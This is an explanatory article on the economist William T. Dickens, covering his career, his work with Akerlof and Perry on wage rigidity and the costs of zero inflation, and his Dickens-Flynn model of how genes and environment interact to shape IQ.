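# William T. Dickens: his career and his work on labor markets and intelligence

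## Career and present position

William Theodore Dickens (born December 31, 1953) is an American labor economist, now professor emeritus at Northeastern University in Boston. Economists know him mainly for his work on wages and unemployment, especially the argument he made with George Akerlof and George Perry that holding inflation very low can leave unemployment permanently higher. Psychologists know him for a model of how genes and environment together shape IQ, which he built with the intelligence researcher James Flynn. In October 2009 he spoke on human cognitive ability at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of machine intelligence.

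### Posts

Dickens earned a BA in social studies from Bard College in 1976 and a PhD in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1981, according to his March 2020 CV (Dickens, 2020). His two earliest papers are both from 1979. One estimates a statistical model of the US economy, and the other is a discussion paper on work, personality and class for the Group for Work Democracy.

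He started teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, in July 1980, the year before he received his doctorate, and stayed on its faculty for fifteen years. He was an assistant professor until 1987 and an associate professor until June 1995. In July 1995 he became a full professor and also a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. He was a visitor at MIT's Sloan School of Management in the spring of 1986, and was affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of academic economists, from 1982 to 1998.

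One of his Berkeley undergraduates was Bryan Caplan, who later became an economist and whose politics are quite different from Dickens's. In a 2012 blog post, *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, Caplan recalls that he often went up to the podium to argue after lectures in an introductory course with 800 students, and that Dickens always had time for him. Caplan calls him "my favorite liberal, bar none". The two are friends, though Caplan says they frequently disagree.

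Dickens also used his research in court and at legislative hearings. In January 1988 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on whether federal labor law still protected collective bargaining. In February 1989 he appeared in federal court to address whether California had deliberately discriminated against women when it set state salaries in the 1930s.

In 1993 he took leave from Berkeley to spend a year as a senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president. It was his only time in government. The chair was Laura Tyson, with whom he had edited a book on trade and employment in 1988. By his own account, he advised on many labor and macroeconomic questions and helped to develop legislation on welfare reform, workplace safety, the move from school to work and the return of unemployed people to jobs. He directed the Council's preparations for a special meeting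 of G7 ministers on job creation, where he acted as Tyson's deputy and advised her and Vice President Al Gore. He also ran a group that drew up plans for stricter enforcement of anti-discrimination laws.

He then went to Brookings as a visiting fellow in July 1994 rather than returning to teaching, and he was a senior fellow there from July 1995 to July 2007. He did much of his best-known work in these years, including the papers on low inflation and the first papers with Flynn. He also directed a network of researchers studying community development in poor neighborhoods from 1996 to 2001. From 2002 he ran the International Wage Flexibility Project with the economist Erica Groshen. Teams from thirteen countries used records of individual workers' pay to measure how readily wages adjust, and the European Central Bank sponsored the work.

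His interest in intelligence testing seems to have first appeared in print soon after he arrived. In the summer of 1995 he published an article with Thomas Kane and Charles Schultze about whether to believe *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's 1994 book on IQ and social class in America. Five years later he consulted for the lawyers defending a Maryland school district against charges of reverse discrimination in admissions to its programs for gifted children.

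Dickens left his resident post at Brookings in the summer of 2007 but remained a non-resident senior fellow until June 2016. He spent the 2007–08 academic year at the University of Maryland as the Thomas C. Schelling Visiting Professor, and joined Northeastern University in June 2008 as Distinguished Professor of Economics and Social Policy. According to Northeastern's announcement of the appointment, he spent his first academic year away from Boston, at the Russell Sage Foundation, a social science foundation in New York, where he worked in an interdisciplinary group studying how far cognitive ability can change.

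From August 2009 to December 2015 he was a visiting scholar at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central banking system. He advised the bank's research staff and briefed its president on matters related to his research before meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. His CV from August 2009 lists Northeastern, the Boston Fed, Brookings and the wage project as current commitments (Dickens, 2009). He held these posts when he spoke at the Singularity Summit two months later, and most of them concerned wages and monetary policy.

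Northeastern promoted him to University Distinguished Professor in June 2011. He became interim chair of the economics department in July 2013 and was its chair from that December until June 2018.

Dickens is now University Distinguished Professor Emeritus of Economics and Public Policy at Northeastern University, according to his university profile, *William Dickens*. The rest of the profile is out of date. It still lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings and a visiting scholar at the Boston Fed, but Dickens says those posts ended in 2016 and 2015, respectively. The date he became emeritus is unclear. A photo caption in Northeastern Global News' *Will China's deflation impact the US economy?*, a story about the fall in Chinese consumer prices in July 2023, gives his title without "Emeritus". He probably retired after that, though a caption is weak evidence.

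He seems to have published little research since 2020. His most recent journal article appears to be a study of microcredit, the small loans that banks make to groups of very poor borrowers who are liable for one another's debts. It went online in September 2019 and into print three years later. In *The role of inequity aversion in microloan defaults*, Jordan, Dickens and colleagues (2022) point out that some borrowers will miss payments through bad luck, and that a default then depends partly on whether the rest of the group is willing to pay extra. Earlier efforts to reduce defaults had assumed that the problem was free-riding, in which some borrowers leave others to pay.

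He has appeared more often in the press, mostly on inflation. When US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, he dismissed talk of corporate greed as "a convenient political meme" in Northeastern University's *What is greedflation and is it driving higher prices*, and blamed supply shortages instead. Early the next year, when the rate had fallen to 6.4%, he was still "rather pessimistic" in Northeastern University's *Inflation rate at 6.4%*. Later in 2023 he told Voice of America that he expected deflation in China to persist, a comment collected on his press page, Northeastern University's *William (Bill) Dickens*.

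### Collaborators

Dickens has written most of his important papers with other people, and the changes in his interests are easiest to follow through them.

The first was George Akerlof, a Berkeley colleague who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In 1982 the two published "The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance", an early attempt to put a psychological mechanism into a formal economic model. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's actions or self-image. In the model, rational people choose their beliefs, and they may choose a false one to avoid this discomfort. For instance, a worker in a dangerous job may prefer to believe it is safe, and then not use protective equipment. Dickens returned to the idea in several papers on safety regulation and crime during the 1980s.

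Dickens also worked with Akerlof on inflation, joined by George Perry, an economist at Brookings. The three published "The Macroeconomics of Low Inflation" in 1996. In October of that year they presented their argument to the governors and staff of the Federal Reserve. In 2000 they published a second long paper, on how firms and workers take inflation into account when they set wages and prices.

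Dickens and Kevin Lang worked on the theory that the labor market has two separate parts, one with good jobs and one with bad, and that some workers in the bad part could do the good jobs but cannot get them. They published their first joint test of the theory in 1985 and kept writing together for two decades, on subjects including unemployment in Sri Lanka and racial discrimination in hiring. Dickens and Lawrence Katz studied the related question of why some industries pay more than others for what looks like the same work. In 1989, Dickens published a paper with Katz, Lang and Lawrence Summers, a future US Treasury secretary, on why firms spend money monitoring employees.

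James Flynn, who taught in New Zealand, had documented the long rise in IQ scores now called the Flynn effect. He and Dickens published their model in *Psychological Review* in 2001 and replied to its critics in 2002. In 2006, they reported that the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans had narrowed.

Dickens's latest long partnership is with Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who studies twins. Between 2009 and 2015 they wrote a series of papers, with Christopher Beam and others, on how genetic and environmental influences on mental ability develop as children grow up. Several of these papers use data from the Louisville Twin Study, which followed twins in Kentucky for decades. From 2015 Dickens was a consultant on a grant to revive the study. Turkheimer's group is still working with the data. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues,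 2026), which Turkheimer co-wrote without Dickens, uses the data to study rising test scores.

His work outside these partnerships includes research on how company campaigns affect workers' votes on unionizing and a trial of rapid malaria tests in Ugandan drug shops.

### Terms from psychology and economics

An IQ is a score on tests of mental ability, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115. A score of 100 means average performance compared with the sample of people on whom the publisher standardized the test. Publishers periodically restandardize their tests and reset the average to 100.

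This resetting hides the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next that researchers found in many countries in the twentieth century. Giangrande and colleagues describe two ways to detect it. Researchers can give the same people an old test and a new one. If they score lower on the new test, the population must have improved between the two, because a score of 100 now requires a better performance. Researchers can also give the same test to people born in different years. Scores rose about 3 points a decade over at least the twentieth century, but researchers disagree about whether the rise has continued, slowed or reversed in recent years.

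Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. If *V* stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, then in the simplest case, where genetic and environmental influences just add up,

$$h^2 = \frac{V_{\text{genes}}}{V_{\text{genes}} + V_{\text{environment}}}$$

Estimates of IQ's heritability rise with age, from about 40% in childhood to more than 60% in adulthood, according to the 2023 review *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*.

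Heritability describes differences among the members of a population, in the environments they happen to have, and doesn't limit how far a trait can change. A heritability of 60% for IQ therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a person's IQ comes from genes, or that only the other 40% is open to change. For example, if IQ variance is 225 (15 squared) and heritability is 60%, genes account for 135 and environment for 90. A reform that made schools and homes more alike and halved the environmental part to 45 would raise heritability to 135 out of 180, or 75%. Nobody's genes would have changed, and average scores might well have risen if the reform worked by improving the worst schools. Similarly, height is highly heritable, yet average height rose in many countries over the twentieth century as people ate better and fell ill less often.

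Sauce and Matzel (2018) argue in *The Paradox of Intelligence* that genes and environments affect each other in ways that current methods can hardly separate, so standard estimates of genetic influence include some effects that also depend on the environment. Not every researcher would accept this argument, but even if it is wrong, a highly heritable trait can still be changed.

A nominal wage is pay before any adjustment for inflation, and a real wage is what that pay will buy. If someone earns $20 an hour and gets no raise in a year when prices rise 3%, their nominal wage stays the same and their real wage falls by about 3%. If prices had stayed the same, the employer could have made the same saving only by cutting the $20. Dickens's argument about low inflation starts from employers' reluctance to make such cuts.

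## Wages, unemployment and low inflation

In his early research, Dickens studied why people who seem equally good at a job often earn very different wages. In his work on inflation, he studied the related problem of what happens to employment when wages fail to adjust.

### Why similar workers earn different pay

In the simplest model of a competitive labor market, two equally good workers in equally pleasant jobs earn the same. If one employer pays more, workers apply there until the pay comes down. Economists who trust this model attribute any remaining pay gap to unmeasured differences, such as a difference in skill or a drawback of the job.

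Dual labor market theory divides jobs into a good, or primary, sector, where pay rises with schooling and experience, and a bad, or secondary, sector, where it hardly rises with either. The theory holds that some capable workers are stuck in the secondary sector.

The theory was hard to test because surveys don't record which sector a worker is in. Earlier researchers had guessed from industry or occupation. In *Testing Dual Labor Market Theory* (1985), Dickens and Lang found that these guesses were often wrong. In the cases they examined, at least half of the full-time, prime-age men assigned to the secondary sector probably belonged in the primary one. The studies with the fewest such errors had given the theory the most support.

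In their main test, also from 1985, Dickens and Lang avoided the guesswork by estimating the sectors and the wages together. They used data on male heads of household from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. There was one wage equation for each sector:

$$\ln w_i = X_i\beta_p + e_{pi} \;\;\text{(primary)}, \qquad \ln w_i = X_i\beta_s + e_{si} \;\;\text{(secondary)}$$

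$w_i$ is a worker's wage, $X_i$ is a list of characteristics such as schooling and experience, the $\beta$s give the value of each characteristic in that sector, and the $e$s stand for everything else. A third equation gave each worker a score based on similar characteristics, and a worker with a score above zero was in the primary sector. Dickens and Lang could not observe the scores or the sectors. They looked for the parameter values that made the wages in the survey most likely, assuming that the unexplained parts of all three equations were normally distributed.

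Two wage equations fitted the data significantly better than one. Schooling and experience raised pay in the primary sector but had no statistically significant effect in the secondary sector, as the theory predicts. The results also suggested that Black men faced barriers to primary jobs. If workers could choose freely, they would weigh the extra pay in the primary sector against how much they disliked secondary work. Using an assumption about how much that dislike differed between Black and white men, Dickens and Lang found that free choice couldn't explain the racial difference in who held primary jobs.

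Critics replied that a single labor market could produce the same pattern if wages varied more among some kinds of workers than others. They also objected that the results depended on the assumed normal distribution. Dickens and Lang (1987), in *A Goodness of Fit Test of Dual Labor Market Theory*, responded by comparing each model's predicted wages with the actual wages of 1,696 men. When they grouped wages into one-dollar bands, the dual model passed with a test statistic of 28.4, which a correct model would exceed about one time in ten. The single-market model clearly failed, with a statistic of 67.5, even though it had 22 adjustable parameters and the dual model had 21.

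The dual model failed when Dickens and Lang used 25-cent wage bands, apparently because wages cluster at round numbers. They also conceded that small departures from the normal distribution could affect their test for racial barriers, and that they couldn't tell by how much. Their evidence that one wage equation is not enough is therefore stronger than their evidence about racial barriers.

Dickens and Katz found a similar puzzle when they compared industries. In work published in 1987, they adjusted for workers' personal characteristics and location, but a substantial part of the variation in pay was still associated with industry. Rival explanations are that high-paying industries hire people with skills that surveys don't measure, or that they pay extra to make up for danger or discomfort. According to Caplan's 2012 post on Econlib, Dickens replies that even secretaries and janitors seem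 to earn more in these industries.

This is a good reply to the second explanation, because a secretary in an oil company's office doesn't face the dangers of a drilling rig. It's less effective against the first, because an employer who pays secretaries more can also choose better ones.

According to the efficiency wage hypothesis, firms can benefit from paying more than they must, because higher pay makes employees less likely to quit, slack or steal. The 1989 paper by Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers gave this idea some indirect support. In the simplest economic model of crime, a firm could deter theft cheaply by checking rarely and punishing very harshly. But real firms spend a lot on monitoring and don't impose enormous penalties. The four economists argued that plausible reasons for this behavior would, in some circumstances, also justify paying workers more than firms must.

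Schooling raises a similar question, since graduates' higher pay doesn't by itself show that school made them more productive. Dickens and Caplan debated this in a series of blog posts. Caplan thinks most of the extra pay comes from signaling, in which a degree shows employers that someone was already able and diligent. In *My Reply to Bill*, he puts signaling's share at 80%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Dickens found waste on that scale hard to believe. If school were mainly an expensive way to sort people, he argued, a college could prosper by sorting them slightly better. Caplan answered that a college with easier requirements would attract weaker students, which would cancel the benefit. Dickens enjoyed the reversal of their usual roles, with Caplan alleging a huge market failure and Dickens defending private ingenuity.

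### The argument against zero inflation

In 1996 US inflation was below 3% and unemployment was below 5.5%, but some politicians and economists wanted the Federal Reserve to aim for zero inflation. Senator Connie Mack had introduced a bill to make price stability the Fed's only goal. Standard theory gave the zero-inflation target some support. As Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996) explain in *The Macroeconomics of Low Inflation*, most models assumed a "natural rate" of unemployment. Inflation speeds up when unemployment is below this rate and slows down when it is above, but at the natural rate any level of inflation can continue. In these models, moving to zero inflation would raise unemployment only temporarily.

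The three economists argued that the loss of jobs would be permanent. Their argument starts from downward nominal wage rigidity, employers' tendency not to cut nominal wages even when demand for labor falls. *Low Inflation or No Inflation* (Akerlof, Perry and Dickens, 1996), a shorter piece for policymakers, explains that employers fear wage cuts would damage morale and drive staff away. Most people think it unfair for a firm to cut wages except in extreme circumstances, but most don't think it unfair if wages fail to keep up with high inflation.

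The second step in the argument is that some firms always need to lower real wages. Tastes change and competitors appear, so even in good times some firms do badly while others grow. Inflation lets struggling firms reduce real pay without cutting nominal wages.

Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour and needs to reduce real pay by 2% to keep employing all its workers. If inflation is 3%, it can raise the wage by about 1%, to $20.20, and its workers will be able to buy about 2% less. If inflation is zero, it has to cut the wage to $19.60. If it refuses, it will be paying about 2% too much and will employ fewer people. At 1% inflation, a wage freeze would achieve about half the needed cut. If inflation stays at zero and the firm needs another 2% cut the next year, a wage still frozen at $20 will be about 4% too high.

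In the third step, average real wages and costs are higher across the economy because these firms pay more than they otherwise would. Firms pass higher costs on in prices, so inflation would rise unless something else held wages down. In the model, higher unemployment holds them down by making workers settle for less. Some firms are always in trouble, so the extra unemployment lasts as long as inflation stays near zero.

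Akerlof and Dickens (2007), in *Unfinished Business in the Macroeconomics of Low Inflation*, express this in one equation. If $\pi$ is the inflation rate, the unemployment rate that keeps inflation steady is

$$u(\pi) = H + \frac{S(\pi)}{b + \alpha}$$

$H$ is a constant, and $S(\pi)$ is the percentage by which wage rigidity pushes real wages above the level that firms and workers would otherwise agree on. $S(\pi)$ grows at an increasing rate as inflation nears zero. In the denominator, $b$ measures how much a rise in unemployment lowers the real wage that workers accept, and $\alpha$ measures how much it raises the output of the last worker hired. The 1996 and 2000 papers set $\alpha$ to zero in their main simulations, mostly because firms seem to include overhead in their costs when they set prices. If they do, the relevant measure is average output per worker, which tends to rise rather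 than fall with employment in the short run.

The sum $b + \alpha$ is also the slope of the short-run Phillips curve, which shows how much inflation falls when unemployment rises and expected inflation stays the same. Economists usually put this slope at about one half for the United States, so the effect on unemployment is about twice $S$. Real wages that are only 0.75% too high would add 1.5 percentage points to unemployment.

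This effect is much larger than studies of individual firms would suggest, where a 1% rise in wages reduces employment by 0.2% to 0.9%. Akerlof and Dickens argue that those estimates don't apply here because they assume that only one firm's wages rise. When costs rise everywhere, each firm's lower output reduces people's incomes, and so reduces demand for other firms' products.

In their 1996 paper, Dickens and his coauthors simulated an economy with thousands of firms whose fortunes changed at random. In the main simulation, a permanent fall in inflation from 2% to zero raised unemployment by 1.5 percentage points. When they instead estimated a Phillips curve from historical data, the rise was 2.6 points. Their best estimate was that a fall from 3% to zero would raise unemployment by between 1 and 3 points. In one exercise with the estimated model, unemployment settled between 5.5% and 6%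 with inflation at 3%, and more than 2 points higher with inflation at zero.

In 2000, Akerlof, Dickens and Perry added a second reason for the same trade-off in *Near Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long Run Phillips Curve*. They argued that people tend to ignore inflation when it is very low, so a moderate rate keeps real wages lower and employment higher.

### Evidence and objections

There is good evidence that employers rarely cut nominal wages. In 1962, when US inflation was about 1%, 47% of production workers in nonunion manufacturing firms got no general raise, but fewer than one in a thousand worked for a firm that made a general wage cut. Some other researchers had found frequent cuts, but Akerlof and colleagues point out that they calculated wage changes from interviews with workers a year apart, and many people misremember their pay. When the economist John Shea matched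 some of these workers to their union contracts, he found that pay had fallen in 21% of cases according to the survey but in only 1.3% according to the contracts.

The evidence that rigidity raises unemployment across the economy is weaker. When the three economists added rigidity to a standard Phillips curve, the curve predicted postwar US inflation only marginally better, and the estimates of the added terms weren't statistically significant. They said this was to be expected because inflation had mostly been too high for rigidity to matter much. Robert Gordon, a discussant of the 1996 paper, estimated in 1998 that the unemployment rate consistent with steady inflation rose from the early 1960s to the early 1980s and then fell. This rate was high when inflation was high, whereas the model predicts it should be low, though other causes could have hidden an effect of rigidity.

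Dickens and his coauthors put more weight on the Great Depression. The standard model predicts that prices should have fallen faster and faster throughout the 1930s, because unemployment stayed so high. Instead, prices fell at first and then sometimes rose. Their model, estimated from postwar data, followed this pattern with what they call "uncanny accuracy". The result is impressive because they didn't fit the model to the 1930s, but it covers only one unusual episode.

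The main objection is that firms and workers may set wages differently once they get used to low inflation. Hogan (1997), in *What Does Downward Nominal-Wage Rigidity Imply for Monetary Policy?*, made this case at the Bank of Canada, which was already aiming for inflation between 1% and 3%. If inflation is 3%, a firm can cut real pay by about 6% by freezing wages for two years. At zero inflation a freeze doesn't cut real pay, so the firm may become more willing to cut nominal wages. Firms may also give smaller raises in good years, since they know a raise will be hard to take back. In that case low inflation would raise pay at struggling firms but hold it down at successful ones, and average real wages might hardly change.

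Hogan examined private-sector union contracts in Canada. Wage freezes made up 7.4% of settlements in 1984–87, when inflation was about 4%, and 11.9% in 1992–95, when it was between 0.2% and 2.1%. The increase was small given how far inflation had fallen. Big raises had also become less common, as one would expect if firms were being cautious. But the number of freezes depends heavily on the definition. The economist Pierre Fortin had found that 47% of settlements in 1992–94 were freezes, because he used a different set of contracts and looked only at the first year of each. Hogan concluded that the case for a higher Canadian inflation target was weak.

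Akerlof and colleagues had already replied to the idea that workers would get used to wage cuts. Interviews led them to think that workers resist cuts because they see them as unfair and suspect their employers' motives, and that years of stable prices wouldn't change this. During the Depression, workers apparently became more resistant in the later 1930s, after prices had fallen a great deal.

This reply doesn't address the possibility that firms hold back raises. Michael Elsby later found signs in both American and British data that they do. Once he allowed for this, the estimated effect of rigidity on average wage growth was much closer to zero, and he concluded that rigidity may not be a strong argument against low inflation targets. His finding seems to be the most serious problem for the 1996 model, because if $S$ is small, so is the effect on unemployment.

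Akerlof and Dickens argue that most other estimates of $S$ are too low. Reporting errors make wages look more flexible than they are, and simple calculations miss how a wage cut blocked in one year carries over into the next. Most of the data also come from periods when inflation was well above zero. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect at zero inflation than earlier data show, but they don't rule out the kind of caution Elsby found.

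Economists also disagree about whether the work changed policy. In a 2007 discussion published with Akerlof and Dickens's paper, Summers said that no central bank had explicitly adopted the analysis, and that those with higher targets were worried about deflation rather than unemployment. Perry replied that the Federal Reserve had given the ideas some attention. Dickens said that New Zealand's central bank had considered the research when it raised its target, and that zero inflation was no longer a serious option anywhere. The Fed adopted a formal 2% inflation target in 2012 and kept it when it revised its strategy in August 2025.

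### Measuring wage rigidity across countries

Dickens ran the International Wage Flexibility Project with Groshen to find out how common wage rigidity is. Earlier studies disagreed even about the same country. In the United States, company records showed almost no wage cuts, while household surveys seemed to show many.

The project's main paper, "How Wages Change", came out in 2007. Teams from thirteen countries had taken part in the project, but the paper covers sixteen countries and 31 data sets. The researchers plotted 360 distributions of year-to-year wage changes for people who stayed in the same job. They corrected for reporting errors and looked for signs that something had blocked low or negative changes. Many changes of exactly zero and few cuts suggest downward nominal wage rigidity. Changes that bunch around the expected rate of inflation, with few below it, suggest real wage rigidity,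 in which workers resist any loss of purchasing power.

The team found both kinds, but the amounts varied a lot between countries. Nearly every country had some asymmetry in the lower half of the distribution. Differences in unions' role in wage bargaining seemed to explain part of the variation between countries.

A little inflation helps a firm that can't cut nominal wages, but not one whose workers insist on raises that match inflation. The case for a positive inflation target is therefore weaker in countries where real wage rigidity is the main problem.

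More recent research also suggests that wages are rigid, but it complicates the explanation. *Low Inflation or No Inflation* had stressed employers' fears about morale and staff retention. *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* surveyed Americans receiving unemployment insurance. Most said they would have accepted a pay cut of 5–10% to save their jobs, and a third would have accepted 25%, yet employers had hardly ever discussed a cut with them. Asked why, only 16% said that cuts would have hurt morale or driven away the best workers, while 39% didn't think a cut would have saved their job and about four in ten didn't know. But these answers come from people who lost their jobs, and employers may have worried more about those who stayed.

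Economists still use wage rigidity to explain inflation and unemployment. In *Heterogeneous Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2023) built a model in which the rigidity varies between types of labor. The model's Phillips curve is steep when unemployment is low and flat when it is high, and it matches about forty years of US data well. This implies that few jobs are lost when high inflation is brought down. Where the curve is flat, though, a small further fall in inflation comes with a large rise in unemployment, much as Dickens and his coauthors had argued.

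### Vacancies and unemployment after 2008

After the 2008 financial crisis, Dickens turned to another explanation for lasting unemployment, a shortage of skills. Unemployment normally falls as job vacancies rise, a relationship economists call the Beveridge curve. During the recovery, US vacancies rose, but unemployment stayed higher than it had previously been at the same level of vacancies. Some economists took this as a sign that the unemployed lacked the skills employers needed. If so, lower interest rates and more government spending could do little to help them.

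In 2012, while Dickens was a visiting scholar at the Boston Fed, he and Rand Ghayad, a doctoral student at Northeastern, divided the unemployed by how long they had been out of work. Among people unemployed for less than 27 weeks, the old relationship between vacancies and unemployment still held. It had shifted only among the long-term unemployed, and the shift appeared across age groups, industries and levels of education.

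A general skills shortage doesn't fit this pattern well, because it should also have made it harder for people who had just lost their jobs to find work, and it should have affected some industries and levels of education much more than others. The result isn't conclusive, because when hiring slows for everyone, the number of long-term unemployed grows especially fast. It also doesn't show why the long-term unemployed were doing badly. They might have searched less, or employers might have avoided them.

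Ghayad tested the second possibility by sending employers fictitious résumés. Applicants who had been out of work for more than six months got few replies, even when they had experience in the industry. Applicants who lacked that experience but had lost their jobs recently got more. A gap in work history, rather than a lack of skills, therefore seems to have been the obstacle for at least some of the long-term unemployed.

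## The Dickens-Flynn model of IQ

Dickens started working on intelligence because the Clinton administration asked Brookings for a briefing on what *The Bell Curve* meant for its workforce policies. The job went to Dickens, who had just come from the Council of Economic Advisers. According to Northeastern's *Labor market economist studies changes in IQ* (2009), the briefing became the 1995 article he wrote with Kane and Schultze for *The Brookings Review*. The article caught James Flynn's attention, and the two later worked on a puzzle that Flynn's findings had created.

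### The IQ paradox

The Dickens-Flynn model addresses a puzzle that grew out of a debate about race. In 1973 the psychologist Arthur Jensen asked whether environment alone could explain why white Americans scored about 15 points higher on IQ tests than Black Americans. He relied on studies of twins and other relatives, which suggested that the heritability of IQ was about 75%.

His arithmetic is simple if IQ is measured in standard deviations, so that its total variance is 1. If heritability is $h^2$, environment accounts for the remaining $1-h^2$ of the variance, and one standard deviation of environment is worth $\sqrt{1-h^2}$ standard deviations of IQ. To produce an IQ gap of $d$ standard deviations, two groups' environments must therefore differ by

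$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1-h^2}}$$

standard deviations. With $h^2 = 0.75$, one standard deviation of environment is worth half a standard deviation of IQ, or 7.5 points. A 15-point gap then needs a difference of 2. The average Black American would have to live in an environment as bad for IQ as the worst 2% of white environments, which seemed impossible. A lower heritability weakens the argument but doesn't remove it. Herrnstein and Murray adopted 60%, in a passage quoted in *Missing compared to what?*, a later article on heritability. At that figure the gap needs 1.6 standard deviations, or about the worst 6%.

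In 1987 Flynn showed that in many countries the current generation outscored the previous one by 9 to 20 points. Genes can't change that fast, so the cause had to be environmental. But by Jensen's arithmetic, environment could not have produced a 20-point gain, because the new generation's average environment would have had to be in the top 0.4% of the previous generation's.

*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, Flynn and Dickens's (2001) summary of their paper for general readers, gives more extreme figures: the lowest 1% for the racial gap and the top 0.1% for the gain between generations. It doesn't show the calculation, but both figures would follow if environment accounted for a little under 19% of the variance instead of 25%, perhaps because measurement error accounted for the difference.

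### How the model works

In his arithmetic, Jensen treated genes and environment as separate influences. Dickens proposed that the two become linked, because people tend to end up in environments that suit their abilities. In the reciprocal effects model, a person's ability affects their environment, which in turn affects their ability.

Flynn and Dickens illustrate this with basketball. A child whose genes make them slightly taller and quicker than average will probably be a bit better at the game. They enjoy it more and practice more, so they improve and may make the school team and get professional coaching. An identical twin raised in another home would probably follow a similar path. A twin study would attribute the twins' similar skill to their genes, although much of that skill came from practice and coaching.

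The following equations are a simplified version of the model, not the ones in the 2001 paper:

$$M(t) = aG + bE(t), \qquad E(t) = cM(t-1) + u(t)$$

$M(t)$ is a person's ability in period $t$, $G$ is their genetic endowment, and $E(t)$ is their environment. The environment depends partly on ability in the previous period and partly on $u(t)$, an outside influence such as a good teacher or an illness. The product $bc$ is the strength of the feedback. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

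Suppose $bc$ is 0.6, so that a point of ability gained in one period adds 0.6 points in the next. If a good teacher raises a child's score by 2 points and then leaves, the gain shrinks to 1.2 points, then 0.72, and eventually disappears. If the teacher stays, the gain grows from 2 points to 3.2 and then 3.92, and it approaches 2/(1 − 0.6), or 5 points.

The social multiplier further increases the effect of lasting changes. When basketball appeared on television, more people played and the average player improved, so everyone had to play better to keep up. Suppose each extra point in a group's average ability adds 0.2 points to every member's ability. A lasting 2-point push to the whole group then raises the average by 2/(1 − 0.6 − 0.2), or 10 points. Someone who got the same push alone would gain only about 5 points, because the group's average would hardly move.

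A twin study can understate the effect of environment on IQ. Suppose that genes and outside influences have equal direct effects, but that the outside influences change at random each period while genes stay the same. With feedback of 0.6, the variance due to genes is multiplied by 6.25 and the variance due to outside influences by only about 1.56. Heritability is then 6.25/(6.25 + 1.56), or 80%, even though the direct effects are equal.

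At 80% heritability, Jensen's formula requires an environmental difference of 2.2 standard deviations to explain a 15-point gap. In the simplified model, a lasting difference of 1.1 standard deviations in outside conditions is enough, or 0.56 with the social multiplier. With a difference of 0.56, the typical member of the worse-off group would have conditions at about the 29th percentile of the other group, which is plausible.

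The same process would make heritability rise with age, as it does in real data. In the example it starts at 50%, before any feedback, and climbs to 65%, 72% and eventually 80%.

The model would also explain why preschool programs tend to raise IQ quickly at first, then more slowly, and why the gains fade after children leave and the outside stimulation ends. In *New Model of IQ Development* (2001), an American Psychological Association press release about the paper, Dickens and Flynn suggest that gains might last if programs taught children to seek out demanding experiences for themselves. They also conclude, "Adult IQ is influenced mainly by adult environment." In *Testing the Dickens/Flynn model*, Flynn (2012) describes childhood as a tug of war between the environment that parents impose and the one that children create for themselves, and says parents' efforts can't be decisive in the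 long term.

The model shows that small, lasting changes in environment could have caused the Flynn effect, but it doesn't identify those changes. Flynn and Dickens "very tentatively" suggest better schooling and nutrition, smaller families, and more demanding work and leisure as possible causes.

### Critics and replies

In one of two critiques of the model published in *Psychological Review* in 2002, John Loehlin argued that IQ is persistent, meaning that a person's past ability affects present ability directly as well as through the environment. In the simplified model, if persistence carried over another 0.3 of last period's ability, the total carryover would be 0.9, and a lasting 2-point push would eventually raise ability by 20 points even without a social multiplier. With a total of 1 or more, ability would never stabilize. Dickens and Flynn replied that IQ isn't persistent enough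 to cause the problems Loehlin described. Their answer depends on the data, and it leaves the model vulnerable if persistence turns out to be higher.

In the other critique, *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means* (2002), Rowe and Rodgers argued that if IQ and environment had become more closely correlated over time, IQ scores should have become more spread out. Stronger feedback would have this effect in the simplified model. Raising $bc$ from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the standard deviation of scores by about 29%. But a push that raises everyone's score equally leaves the spread unchanged. Dickens and Flynn replied that the correlation hadn't grown much, so the model needn't imply a wider spread.

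In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)* (2009), Dickens used a table to answer broader objections from other critics point by point. The first set comes from a 2005 review by Jensen and the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who argued that the racial gap in IQ is largely genetic. They said the model implies that the gap should grow with age, but that it is about one standard deviation at all ages. Dickens replied that most of the growth could happen in the first three years of life, and that the samples used to standardize IQ tests do show the gap growing. Rushton and Jensen also said there was no evidence that the correlation between genes and environment is large or increases with age. Dickens answered that rising heritability is such evidence, and that Jensen had explained it this way in 1998. This evidence is rather weak, though, because Dickens and Flynn designed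 the model partly to explain rising heritability.

Michael Mingroni's *Resolving the IQ paradox* (2007) attributes the Flynn effect to heterosis, or hybrid vigor, a genetic effect in which the children of less closely related parents tend to have higher values of some traits. As people left small, isolated communities for cities, they increasingly had children with partners from elsewhere. IQ could then rise without any improvement in the environment.

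Mingroni also noted that height, head size, myopia and autism had all increased along with IQ. This suggests a common cause, and feedback between ability and environment can't plausibly explain increases in height or myopia. Dickens called this the "best argument that critics have made", but gave several reasons to doubt it. In the United States, people stopped getting taller around 1952 while IQ kept rising. In Norway, height increased at the upper end of the distribution, but IQ rose most at the lower end. The rise in autism might reflect more frequent diagnosis. He also thought the effects of heterosis were far too small to explain the gains in IQ.

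Mingroni also criticized the model itself, calling the social multiplier circular because average IQ raises individual IQ, which raises average IQ. Dickens replied that scientists routinely use simultaneous equations to describe causes that run in both directions. Mingroni also questioned whether an environment that results from a person's genes should count as environmental. Dickens thought the label was beside the point, because if feedback magnifies the effects of genes, it should also magnify the effects of outside changes, and researchers can test whether it does.

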